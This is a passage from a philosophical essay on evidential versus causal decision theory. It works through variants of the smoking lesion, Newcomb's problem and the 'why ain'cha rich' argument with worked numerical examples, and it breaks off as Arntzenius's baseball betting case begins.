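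The story leaves out how the lesion gets people to smoke, but most plausibly it gives them an urge. Suppose everyone with the lesion feels a strong urge to smoke, as does one in eight people without it. Suppose also that 90% of people with the urge smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. These figures give the same smoking rates as above, and the lesion now affects smoking only through the urge.

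If Susan feels the urge, her credence that she has the lesion is 2/3. Her credence in cancer is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.05 = 0.55, and it stays at 0.55 whether she smokes or not, so

V(smoke) = 10 − 55 = −45
V(abstain) = −55

If she doesn't feel the urge, she can be sure she has no lesion. Her credence in cancer is then 0.05, and the scores are 5 for smoking and −5 for abstaining. EDT recommends smoking by a margin of 10 whether or not she feels the urge. The urge is bad news, since it raises her credence in cancer from 0.2 to 0.55, but she already has that news when she chooses. The barometer in Ruth's hall works the same way.

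Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey both developed this reply in the early 1980s. It is named after a tickle. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) gives the example of a player in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the box. People don't usually have such helpful sensations, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, a proposition describing her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle.

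Let T be the metatickle, L the lesion and A the act of smoking. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, by the philosopher Saira Khan, sets out Eells's argument for a smoking case in these steps:

1. The lesion can influence a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires, so P(A | T and L) = P(A | T and not L).
2. She knows her beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1, and therefore P(A | L) = P(A | not L).
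3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so P(L | A) = P(L | not A).
4. Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion, so P(cancer | A and T) = P(cancer | T).

Eells also had to assume that the lesion doesn't change how the agent decides. Khan quotes him as saying that a rational agent would expect her training and whatever else made her rational to overwhelm any such influence.

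Jeffrey reached the same conclusion without mentioning common causes. In his view, an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, not the ones she began with. By then she knows what she is about to do, so she learns almost nothing more by doing it. He concluded that she should choose the act she expects to rate highest once she has made up her mind.

Eells and Jeffrey wanted EDT to agree with CDT in every case, including Newcomb's problem. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed accepts that the theories disagree there, and uses the tickle defense only to answer objections based on medical cases. Schwarz explains that the only realistic Newcomb problems Ahmed admits are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two similar people must decide whether to cooperate. EDT recommends cooperating, CDT recommends defecting, and neither answer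 is obviously wrong. If Ahmed is right, EDT's advice isn't clearly bad in any realistic case where the theories disagree.

So the tickle defense handles the version of the case in which Susan can feel the lesion's effect on her, but the critic can then describe a version in which she can't feel it.

### An urge the agent cannot detect

David Lewis granted that if rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who can't quite tell how strong their own desires are. Several other philosophers agreed. In 1987 Paul Horwich, who favours one-boxing, added that a person might know that her beliefs and desires will produce her choice without knowing how.

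Huttegger replies that philosophers comparing two theories should compare the best version of each. CDT also makes demands that real people may fail to meet, such as having sensible credences about everything that depends on their acts. He also borrows Robert Stalnaker's point that if beliefs can be unconscious, beliefs about one's beliefs can be too, so a person could have self-knowledge without being able to put it into words. Comparing the best versions is a reasonable way to choose between theories as guides, but it doesn't answer an argument by counterexample, which needs only one agent with a hidden desire.

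Ahmed, following Horwich, suggests that an agent who didn't know her own credences and utilities couldn't apply a decision theory. Schwarz thinks this is confused. A theory like EDT requires her to choose the act that scores highest by the beliefs and desires she actually has. She may do this reliably without being able to state her credences or utilities, much as people catch balls without knowing mechanics.

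Schwarz seems right about what the theory requires, but it is hard to explain how a hidden desire could make Susan's choice evidence of the lesion. If the desire makes her smoke by bypassing her reasoning, it hardly matters that it is a desire, and the case becomes one of a lesion that interferes with her decision. If it works through her reasoning, smoking must be the rational choice for people with the lesion, and abstaining must be at least permissible for people without it.

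Schwarz constructs a version that meets this condition and calls it Smoking Lesion 2. In this version, the gene gives people such a strong desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Everyone with the gene smokes. People without it have at most a weak desire to smoke. Susan doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know that.

With the earlier cancer rates, suppose that everyone in this population follows EDT. For people with the gene, smoking might be worth 200, so they smoke. People without the gene, who value smoking at 10, abstain because smoking would be a sign of the gene. Susan's credence in cancer is therefore 0.8 if she smokes and 0.05 if she abstains, and by her actual desires

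V(smoke) = 10 − 80 = −70
V(abstain) = −5

CDT still recommends smoking (−10 versus −20). So the theories do disagree in this completion, and everyone in it chooses as EDT recommends.

Schwarz's version also avoids an argument Ahmed offers about agents with incomplete self-knowledge. Suppose Susan knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, this will be her reason. Then abstaining would show only that she responds to bad news. It would tell her nothing about the gene, so smoking would not be worse news after all, which contradicts the supposition. Schwarz answers that in his version Susan does not know that smoking is worse news. It would be good news on balance for a person with the gene, and she can't tell whether she has it.

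Schwarz is not fully convinced that his case is coherent. One reason for doubt is that Susan could ask herself whether she would accept cancer for the sake of smoking. If she finds that she wouldn't, she knows that she doesn't have the gene, her credence in cancer drops to 0.05 whether or not she smokes, and EDT recommends smoking. The case needs someone whose choices depend on the strength of this desire but who can't discover how strong it is, even by asking herself this question. Such a person may be possible. If so, the theories really do disagree about what she should do, but she is much stranger than the smoker in the original story. A defender of EDT can reasonably say that the confident verdict on the ordinary smoker doesn't automatically apply to her.

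### A lesion that changes the decision

Readers of the web forum LessWrong have often argued about whether the smoking lesion can separate EDT from CDT. The argument that it can't is a dilemma. If the lesion changes what people want, Susan learns about it from her own wants, and both theories recommend smoking. If the lesion instead changes how people decide, those who have it aren't following EDT or CDT, so there is no point in asking what either theory recommends to them.

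One reply is that a lesion can interfere with a person's decisions without replacing them. A commenter in the discussion *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* proposes a lesion that gives people a taste for smoking, weakens their resistance to it, and makes them prone to rationalizing the choice to smoke. Susan's decision to smoke would then be further evidence about whether she has the lesion, even to someone who already knew all her preferences and conscious reasoning.

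To put figures on this, suppose that Susan feels the urge, and that among people who feel it, 95% of those with the lesion talk themselves into smoking, compared with 60% of those without it. Her credence that she has the lesion was 2/3. Given that she smokes it is 0.76, and given that she abstains it is 0.2. Her credence in cancer is then 0.62 if she smokes and 0.20 if she doesn't, so

V(smoke) = 10 − 62 = −52
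V(abstain) = −20

Two people with the same urge may reason differently depending on whether they have the lesion, so the urge no longer screens off the act from the lesion. EDT recommends abstaining. CDT uses the agent's credence, before she chooses, that she has the lesion, which is 0.55. It recommends smoking, which has an expected utility of −45, compared with −55 for abstaining.

Eells would reply that a rational agent's training will overwhelm the lesion's effect on her reasoning. But that is an assumption about Susan, and it is false in this version of the story. She can follow EDT as well as she is able and still suspect that if she ends up smoking, it will be because her reasoning went wrong. The forum's dilemma leaves out this possibility. It does show that the critic can't assume both that the lesion changes people's reasoning and that Susan is certain she reasons perfectly.

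Abstaining is much less clearly irrational in this version. The commenter who proposed it would abstain, and compares the choice to Newcomb's problem. A committed two-boxer would smoke. Critics of EDT had hoped for a case in which one-boxers and two-boxers would agree that EDT was wrong, and this completion doesn't provide one.

*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, also from these forum debates, denies that the tickle defense applies to the standard medical version of a problem with the same structure. It still holds that evidential reasoning is the winning approach there. A defender who takes this position no longer has to discuss urges, but has to persuade people that giving up a harmless pleasure is sensible, which nearly everyone denied at the start.

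A comment on *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* offers a different defence of EDT, arguing that the theory does the best anyone could with the information stated and seems wrong only because readers know extra facts. People in the mid-twentieth century could not rule out that a third factor caused both smoking and cancer, or that smoking was harmful enough to outweigh a factor that protected smokers. Without evidence either way, the comment concludes, it was prudent not to smoke. That is good advice for someone who knows only the correlation, and CDT would probably recommend the same, since such a person should give some credence to smoking causing cancer. But Susan's story specifies that smoking is harmless, so this defence applies to a different case.

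The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that interferes even later, by affecting whether people act on their intentions. Suppose that 20% of people try to smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and all of them succeed. Of people who try not to smoke, everyone without the lesion succeeds, but seven in eight of those with it smoke anyway. The smoking rates are again 90% with the lesion and 20% without it, so an observer would collect the same statistics as before.

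Ahmed replies that Susan's real options in such a case are to try to smoke and to try not to. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, but trying to smoke isn't. Her credence in cancer is 0.2 whichever she tries, and there is a 0.175 probability that she will smoke, and enjoy it, even if she tries not to. So

V(try to smoke) = 10 − 20 = −10
V(try not to smoke) = 0.175 × 10 − 20 = −18.25

and EDT recommends trying to smoke, as CDT does with the same figures. Schwarz thinks Ahmed is right about this version. The margin is slightly below 10 because some of those who try to abstain get the pleasure of smoking as well. A critic who put the smoking rates straight into the EDT formula would have scored the wrong acts, since not smoking isn't something everyone in this story can do at will.

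### Deliberation in place of self-knowledge

Eells assumed that Susan knows her beliefs and desires. Ahmed suggests that if she doesn't know them beforehand, she will learn them by deliberating, because she finds out how much she wants to smoke as she becomes confident that she will. Schwarz objects that this knowledge comes too late. Once she is certain that she will smoke, smoking is no longer news, but she has already decided, and EDT can't evaluate abstaining because she gives it zero credence. If she is only leaning towards smoking, learning that she smokes would still be bad news.

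Huttegger tries to show how she could get the information in time. His model follows her credences while she is still thinking. It is easiest to see with a single number, g, for how much more likely she thinks cancer is if she smokes than if she abstains:

g = P(cancer | smoke) − P(cancer | abstain)

V(smoke) − V(abstain) = 10 − 100g

EDT recommends smoking whenever g is below 0.1. On the population figures, g starts at about 0.374.

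The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already modelled this kind of deliberation for Newcomb's problem, and his model raised a problem for Eells and Jeffrey. In it, an agent becomes more confident that she will do whichever act currently scores higher. Skyrms also assumed that g shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty about her act, because by then she has learned whatever she could about herself from the choice.

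Applied to Susan, this leaves her undecided. At first abstaining scores higher, so her probability of smoking falls. This lowers g until it reaches 0.1, where the two acts score the same. If her probability of smoking falls further, smoking scores higher and the probability rises again. Suppose, for illustration, that g follows a symmetrical curve that peaks at 0.374 when she is equally likely to smoke or abstain. Then she settles at about a 7% probability of smoking, unless she began more than 93% sure that she would smoke. CDT simply recommends smoking, so the theories still give different answers.

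Eells responded by supposing that the agent feels an urgency to decide, which pushes her out of this undecided state. Huttegger thinks this changes the theory too much, because how urgently someone decides is not part of her preferences about outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory.

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule that the agent's confidence moves towards the better-scoring act, but drops the assumption that g depends on how close she is to certainty. In his model, g shrinks as she deliberates, because she keeps learning about her own inclinations, and once g reaches zero it stays there. Equal scores don't give her a reason to stop deliberating, because she may have more to learn while the acts are still correlated with the lesion.

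If g halves with each round of thought, it goes from 0.374 to 0.187 and then to 0.094. Susan leans towards abstaining at first, but at 0.094 smoking scores higher, and its advantage grows towards 10 as g approaches zero. Huttegger's result doesn't depend on this rate, and g doesn't have to reach zero, as long as it falls far enough below 0.1 to reverse her deliberation. He works this out for Newcomb's problem, where the deliberator ends up taking both boxes, and Khan shows that the result carries over to smoking cases with payoffs of the same form.

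Everything in Huttegger's argument follows from g shrinking, so a sceptic might say that he has assumed what he needed to prove. He agrees that g won't always shrink enough. Deliberation can cycle, and an agent may believe that hidden factors influence her choice in ways that deliberation can't reveal. In his terms, an agent acts with integrity if she bases her choice purely on her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts. EDT and CDT agree for an agent who believes that she acts with integrity and has access to those attitudes. They may still disagree for Susan if she suspects that a lesion is influencing her reasoning. Huttegger considers such an agent to be partly observing herself instead of deciding, which is a fair description, but Lewis thought that she should be given advice too.

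Khan objects that Huttegger's model also doesn't specify exactly how the conditional probabilities approach each other, or how fast they do so compared with the changes in the agent's confidence about what she will do. Khan shows that these details don't matter in smoking cases, because whether smoking scores higher depends only on the difference between the two probabilities, and the process drives that difference towards zero whatever path the probabilities take.

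They are not harmless in Death in Damascus, a case due to Gibbard and Harper. Death has predicted which city a woman will be in tomorrow and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and either choice starts to look like a mistake once she is confident of making it. Khan gives survival a value of 10 and fleeing a cost of 1. Fleeing then scores higher when these two probabilities add up to less than 0.9:

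P(Death in Aleppo | stay) + P(Death in Aleppo | flee)

If the probabilities approach each other by equal steps, their sum never changes, so the woman's starting credences determine whether she stays or flees. A sophisticated version of CDT would have her flee with probability 0.474. For Huttegger's evidential deliberator to agree, the probabilities must converge in some other way and meet at exactly the right moment, which Khan considers contrived. So Huttegger hasn't reconciled the theories in general. But Khan's objection doesn't affect Huttegger's result about smoking, which fails only if Susan believes that deliberation can't reveal enough about what makes her choose.

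### Whose behaviour the statistics describe

Suppose that Susan ignores her urges, takes the population statistics as her credences and abstains, as EDT then recommends. Everyone else who applies EDT to those statistics also abstains, with or without the lesion. So the smokers in the statistics must choose by some other method.

This limits how many such followers of EDT there could be. Since 90% of people with the lesion smoke, at most 10% of them can be followers of EDT who abstain. If having the lesion makes no difference to which theory people follow, the same limit applies to the whole population. Under the same assumption, 20% of the followers have the lesion, the same share as in the population, so their rate of cancer is 20%. The 7.3% rate among non-smokers is low because most non-smokers abstain for reasons connected with not having the lesion. A person who abstains because of an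 EDT calculation has a reason without that connection, so for her V(abstain) is −20, not −7.3.

The record doesn't include a value for V(smoke) either, because it contains no followers of EDT who smoke. If Susan expects to smoke only because she has thought through this argument, smoking is no more a sign of the lesion than abstaining is. Then V(smoke) = −10, and she should smoke. If she thinks that someone like her would smoke only if a lesion made them do it, V(smoke) could be as low as −70. EDT's advice depends on which of these she should believe, and that isn't specified in the usual story.

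Sjölander's related claim, that the lesion affects smoking only if some people follow neither theory, depends on the details of his model. He assumes that the lesion doesn't affect people's beliefs or which theory they follow, though he says that both assumptions could be relaxed. His EDT agents also go by the population average, so a stronger personal desire to smoke makes no difference to what they should do. In Schwarz's second version of the case, everyone follows EDT but goes by their own desires, and the gene determines who smokes by changing what people want. Sjölander's conclusion is therefore a good objection to the simplest version of the case, in which the lesion affects neither beliefs nor desires, but it doesn't show that followers of EDT could never produce a correlation between the lesion and smoking.

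Sjölander also notices a "touch of circularity" in how EDT uses statistics. His agents choose an act by looking at the average utility of people who choose it, but that average isn't settled until they have chosen. He answers that an agent's model of the population exists before she acts, and people's choices then make the actual statistics match it. This works if the population contains a mixture of people. But he proves that if everyone followed EDT with the same accurate model, they would all choose the same act. The other act would then have no average utility, because nobody would have chosen it.

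The question underlying these puzzles is which past cases an agent should learn from. Statisticians call this the choice of a reference class. Susan belongs to the whole population, to the people who feel the urge to smoke, and to the people who think about decision theory before smoking, and the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers may differ from one class to another. EDT itself has no rule for picking a class, but it uses her total evidence, so the frequency in a class should guide her only if she knows nothing that sets her apart from its other members in a relevant way.

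The same question arises in medicine. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and the other half are mild cases. A drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. In the hospital's records, 36.8% of patients who got the drug died, compared with 14% of those who didn't. A critic might conclude that a doctor who followed EDT would withhold a drug that helps both groups.

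A doctor might instead have to decide whether to give the drug before learning how ill her patient is. The earlier doctors chose after examining their patients, so their choices were evidence of severity, but hers isn't. Her credence that the patient will die is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.24 if she gives the drug and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 if she doesn't, so EDT recommends giving it. If she had already examined the patient, she would use the death rates for severe or mild cases, and EDT would still recommend the drug.

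Critics sometimes object that a theory which corrects for severity in this way is no longer EDT, because the doctor has to know why the earlier patients got the drug. She does need that knowledge, but she uses it to work out how likely death is given each choice, just as she might use any other fact about the hospital. The EDT formula stays the same. If the hospital had never recorded how ill its patients were, she couldn't get the right figures for CDT from its death rates alone either.

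## Long-run winnings in Newcomb's problem

The choice of a reference class also matters to the best-known argument for one-boxing. When the predictor is reliable, most people who take only the opaque box leave with a million dollars, and most people who take both leave with a thousand. One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. If comparing winnings could settle which act is irrational, nobody would have to rely on intuition.

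Ahmed and Price defend a version of this "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that it does.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to do what CDT calls irrational, and take one box.

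If the predictor is 90% accurate for each act, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. These averages equal V, the value EDT assigns to each act. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that this makes one version of the argument circular. If "average return" just means V, then the claim that rational people maximize their average return is EDT itself, and a causalist (a defender of CDT) has no reason to grant it. Wells therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

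### What stays the same from one play to the next

A single play proves little, since a lucky two-boxer can leave with $1,001,000. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021) is a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica argues that the more often people play, the more likely their average winnings are to be close to $900,000 if they one-box or $101,000 if they two-box. She adds that whatever is rational to choose once is rational to choose repeatedly, as long as people face the same choice each time. But Newcomb's problem describes only one choice, which could be repeated in several ways.

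If many people each play once and the predictor is 90% accurate, one-boxers earn $799,000 more on average than two-boxers. Wells gets the same averages from two people who play once a month for many months. To keep each play a separate choice, he stipulates that the players always believe they are playing only once and forget each play before the next.

Without that stipulation, a person who plays repeatedly may face a different problem, because the predictor can learn from her record. Suppose she plays five times. The opaque box is full the first time, and after that the predictor always forecasts that she will repeat her last choice. She earns $5,000,000 if she takes one box every time, and $1,005,000 if she takes both every time. She does best by taking one box four times and both boxes in the last round, which earns $5,001,000. CDT recommends this because one-boxing in each of the first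 four rounds costs her $1,000 but causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the next box. EDT recommends the same choices, including two-boxing in the last round, because by then she knows the forecast. One-boxing every time earns far more than two-boxing every time, but that doesn't count against CDT, which recommends one-boxing whenever a later forecast depends on it.

Christoph Schmidt-Petri argued in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2005) that Nozick's story is ambiguous between a single game and a repeated one. He built on Lewis's result that Newcomb's problem can be modelled as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which taking one box corresponds to cooperating. According to game theory, he said, players should defect if they play once but cooperate if they play an indefinite number of rounds. He concluded that two-boxers are right about the single game and one-boxers about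 the repeated one, and that each answer looks plausible because readers can imagine either game. He also thought that this removed the need for a supernatural predictor, because the game is symmetrical and two players who both want to maximize their payoffs will act alike, so the "prediction" will come true.

This may well explain why some people favour one box, but it is less convincing as a reading of Nozick. His predictor has a long record with other people, but the player makes only one choice, and nothing in the story suggests that she will play again. Schmidt-Petri's model also needs a predictor with its own payoffs, which Nozick never mentions. Most later authors remove the ambiguity by stipulating a single play, and people still disagree about whether to take one box or two.

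But two-boxers do better if the contents of the box stay the same in every play. If the million is always there, one-boxers make $1,000,000 each time and two-boxers make $1,001,000. If the box is always empty, one-boxers make nothing and two-boxers make $1,000. According to Schwarz in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, Ahmed accepts that two-boxers do better in this kind of repetition, but sees no neutral reason to think this matters.

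### Unequal opportunities

Causalists reply that one-boxers are richer because they were offered more. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 could otherwise have taken only the empty box. In Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the two-boxers answer that there was no million for them to take when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that a good enough predictor who wants to reward irrationality can do so. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone has acted irrationally.

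Wells supports this reply with a variant he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at each player and puts the million in the opaque box if the player's eyes look blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is much richer but passes up $1,000 every month, while Green could not have done better. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, one-boxers will be richer on average, and nobody would take that as a reason to one-box. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans players' brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. In his view, this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour explains Blue's.

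Wells allows that winnings can be evidence of rationality. In another of his examples, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. Players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it for free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000. The coin gives everyone the same chance of a cheque, so the payers are poorer because they choose badly. Wells holds that a difference in winnings is evidence of how rationally people chose only if they had equal opportunities, and in Newcomb's problem they didn't.

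Bluecomb shows that a higher average is not enough to make an act rational. But players in Bluecomb know the colour of their own eyes, so taking one box gives them no further evidence about the money, and EDT recommends taking both, as Wells notes. In Newcomb's problem, a player doesn't know whether her brain has the property that the predictor looks for. An evidentialist (a defender of EDT) can therefore accept everything Wells says about Blue and still take one box when her choice is her only evidence about the money.

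### Counting the wealth a choice creates

Gallow's dialogue is an attempt to state precisely what a fair comparison would be. Write k for a state of the boxes, and let

W(a | b) = Σ P(k|b) u(a,k)

be the average that act a would earn in the circumstances faced by people who choose b. At 90% accuracy the figures are:

| | In one-boxers' circumstances (million there 90% of the time) | In two-boxers' circumstances (million there 10% of the time) |
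|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Taking both | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 one-boxers make with the $101,000 two-boxers make. Chloe thinks this mixes two sets of circumstances, and that the fair comparison is within a column, where two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. She proposes that an act is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the circumstances that people who choose that act can expect.

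Erica finds a problem with Chloe's rule. In another game, each player chooses a black door or a white door. A predictor that is 80% reliable has put $100 behind the door it predicted the player would not choose. People who choose black average $20 but would have averaged $80 by choosing white, and vice versa. Both choices therefore break the rule, even though the player has to make one of them and the doors are symmetrical.

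Chloe next suggests judging strategies, including random ones, and recommends choosing a door at random, with a 50% chance of each. She calculates that this earns $50 on average. Erica replies that if the predictor can foresee which door a player finally picks, the money will still be behind the other door 80% of the time, so the average is still $20.

In the end Chloe decides that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create, not the wealth they end up with. The wealth that an act creates is what the player gets from it minus what the alternative would have given her in the same state:

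wealth created by a = Σ P(k|a) [u(a,k) − u(b,k)]

Choosing either door creates 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −$60, so neither is better and both are permissible. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing creates −$1,000, however accurate the predictor is.

This measure lets causalists connect rationality with money. It is unlikely to persuade an evidentialist, because it counts only what a player adds to the contents of the box. The evidentialist can ask why she should care about adding $1,000 when the alternative is very probably having $1 million.

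### Replies from evidentialists

Ahmed grants that two-boxing is better whatever is in the box, but thinks this is irrelevant. According to Schwarz, Ahmed argues that causalists have only an intuition that it matters how things would have gone if the player had acted differently, whereas imagined repetitions of the problem provide overwhelming evidence that people who pay attention to this consistently do worse.

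Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020) illustrates this complaint. A professor called Causey works in a building with electrical outlets that scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that the person will touch it, it gives them a shock if they touch it and a slightly worse one if they don't. Otherwise it gives no shock, and plays a pleasant tune if touched. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet made, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time. The students who leave the outlets alone get no shocks.

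But Elga also describes an evidentialist, Professor Evidentia, who looks just as foolish. She prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's own good. Last week, a machine in her office gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia would not fire today, so firing is evidence that the visitor was spared. The visitor remembers whether she was shocked, but Evidentia covers her ears to avoid finding out. Elga thinks both professors face the same problem with different details. He suspects that readers find both of them ridiculous partly because they never quite believe that the outlets and the machine work as described. If he is right, the feeling that Causey must be doing something wrong is weak evidence against CDT.

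In his more careful answer, Ahmed counts plays as the same choice when the players have the same information when they choose. Everyone in Newcomb's problem has the same information about the opaque box, so their winnings can be compared, and the one-boxers do better. This criterion also explains why some other comparisons are unfair. Schwarz imagines giving a dinner where guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between stale bread and rotten rat meat. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Ahmed can agree, because the guests have read their menus and know that the two groups have different options.

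Schwarz wants to group players by everything outside their control, including what is in the box. Within each group, two-boxers always do better. He admits that he can't defend this grouping without assuming something a one-boxer would deny, but he thinks Ahmed is no better off, because judging an act by what is foreseeable on the player's evidence, given that she does it, is judging it by V. Schwarz concludes that arguments from winnings always beg the question.

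Lewis had come to a similar conclusion by trying to find some common ground. He wanted both sides to agree that a skilled predictor could make sure that rational people end up poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who puts the million in the box only if it forecasts the choice that EDT calls irrational, and who tells the player so. EDT recommends one box if

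P(million | one box) > P(million | two boxes) + 0.001

and two boxes if the left side is smaller. Suppose EDT recommends two boxes. Then the predictor rewards one-boxing, so the million is almost certain given one box and almost certainly absent given two, and EDT recommends one box after all. If EDT recommends one box, the same reasoning shows that it recommends two. If it is indifferent, neither act is irrational, so the million is never there and two-boxing wins by $1,000. Every possibility leads to a contradiction, so this problem, unlike Newcomb's, is incoherent.

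Some people suggested to Lewis that EDT could recommend two boxes here if the player was already certain that she would follow it, since P(million | one box) would then be undefined. He answered that a player who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating. So an evidentialist never expects, at the moment of choice, to lose out by being rational. She can consistently deny that a predictor could make rational players lose out, while causalists can consistently maintain that this happened to them. Lewis called it a standoff, and Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* (2018) also defends the view that the argument does not resolve the debate.

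*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* raises another objection to the causalists' reply that two-boxers never had an opportunity to win more. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts for her own reasons while, unknown to her, a bystander is ready to make her do the same thing if she wavers. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this cannot also give the causalists' reply. That limits who can give it, but many philosophers reject the usual description of Frankfurt cases, and a causalist can do the same.

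Weatherson argues that evidentialists can't consistently appeal to average winnings, because in some cases followers of EDT end up poorer. In a game he devised, they average 42 units of utility, while followers of a causal theory proposed by Gallow average 127. He isn't arguing that EDT is false. He also shows that changing a single prize in the game can reverse the ranking, even though that prize is irrelevant to the only decision on which the theories disagree. He concludes that average winnings measure which theory would have been best to adopt beforehand, whereas EDT and CDT both evaluate an act by its prospects at the time of choosing.

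Ahmed's restriction to the player's information could avoid the problem, since a follower of EDT in Weatherson's game expects to do well when she makes the disputed choice. But then the argument no longer relies on plain averages, and Schwarz's charge of circularity applies.

Ahmed had also complained that another such case, due to Wells, was unfair because followers of the two theories have different expectations about their own later choices. Weatherson answers that expectations also differ in Newcomb's problem, where a committed two-boxer expects an empty box and a committed one-boxer expects a full one. So if different expectations make a comparison unfair, the original argument fails too.

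### If everyone followed the same theory

Sjölander compares policies instead of players. He ranks each theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made everyone follow it. In his framework, each variable has an equation that fixes its value from its direct causes and a random term, which represents all other influences on it. An agent is one complete set of values for the random terms. To evaluate a policy, he deletes the equation that determines which theory people follow and assigns the chosen theory to everyone.

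He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if people have correct models of the population and the theory they follow affects their utility only through what they do. Under the same assumptions, the best theory is what he calls personal decision theory, in which each agent maximizes her own expected utility under an intervention rather than the population's average. If smoking suits 60% of people and harms the rest, everyone smokes under CDT as he defines it, but only the 60% smoke under personal decision theory.

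In Newcomb's problem, the theory people follow may also affect their winnings by changing the predictor's forecasts. A predictor who goes only by traits such as age, sex and education would make the same forecasts whatever theory people learned, but one who studies eye movements or brain activity might detect the theory and fill the boxes accordingly. Sjölander's model allows for both kinds of predictor.

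Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone follows theory d, average winnings are

x × P(a player takes both) + z × (1 − P(the predictor forecasts both))

Under CDT everyone takes both boxes. Under EDT everyone takes one, provided that the predictor is accurate enough in the existing population. Let q(CDT) and q(EDT) be the probabilities that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when everyone follows CDT or EDT, and define

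Δ = q(CDT) − q(EDT)

The average under CDT minus the average under EDT is then x − zΔ, so CDT does better when Δ < x/z. With x = $1,000 and z = $1,000,000, the cutoff is 0.001.

EDT has the same cutoff. It recommends taking one box when the probability of a two-boxing forecast is more than 0.001 higher for people who take both boxes than for people who take one. This compares people who actually choose differently, whereas Δ is the difference that changing everyone's theory would make. Newcomb's story doesn't state Δ.

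Neal's predictor, who sorts people into categories, can have the same past record whether Δ is 0 or 1. In the example in which he is right about 77% of each kind of player, he forecasts one-boxing for about 31.1% of the population. If a policy-maker then makes everyone follow one theory and the predictor keeps his old forecasts, Δ is 0. People would average about $311,000 under EDT and $1,000 more under CDT. If the predictor instead surveys each category again after the change, he will find that everyone takes the same number of boxes and forecast accordingly, so Δ is 1. The averages are then $1,000,000 under EDT and $1,000 under CDT.

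The predictor's record of forecasting people who choose by their usual methods doesn't show that it could stay as accurate if those methods changed. A reader might still take the story to imply that it would be equally accurate whatever theory people followed. At 90% accuracy, q(CDT) would then be 0.9 and q(EDT) would be 0.1, so Δ would be 0.8 and the averages would be the familiar $101,000 for CDT and $900,000 for EDT. In general, Δ would be 2R − 1, where R is the accuracy, and EDT would do better whenever R was above 0.5005.

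Sjölander adds that a theory that recommends randomizing could do better than either. Suppose the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p² when people take both boxes with probability p. The best policy is then to take both boxes with probability 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than following EDT.

Even if the story did state Δ, the ranking would not show what a player should do once the boxes are in front of her. CDT recommends taking two boxes only when the forecast has already been made. A policy-maker who followed CDT would teach EDT whenever Δ was above 0.001, because the teaching would come before the forecasts and influence them. Schwarz likewise points out that everyone agrees an individual who could choose how to reason before the predictor examined her should choose to reason like a one-boxer.

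## Arntzenius's baseball bets and later cases against evidential decision theory

Causalists can also answer the argument from winnings with a case in which followers of EDT predictably end up poorer. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, describes one about baseball. Mary is going to bet on a long series of games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she is sure that the Yankees will win 90% of them. For each game she must take exactly one of two bets:

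| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

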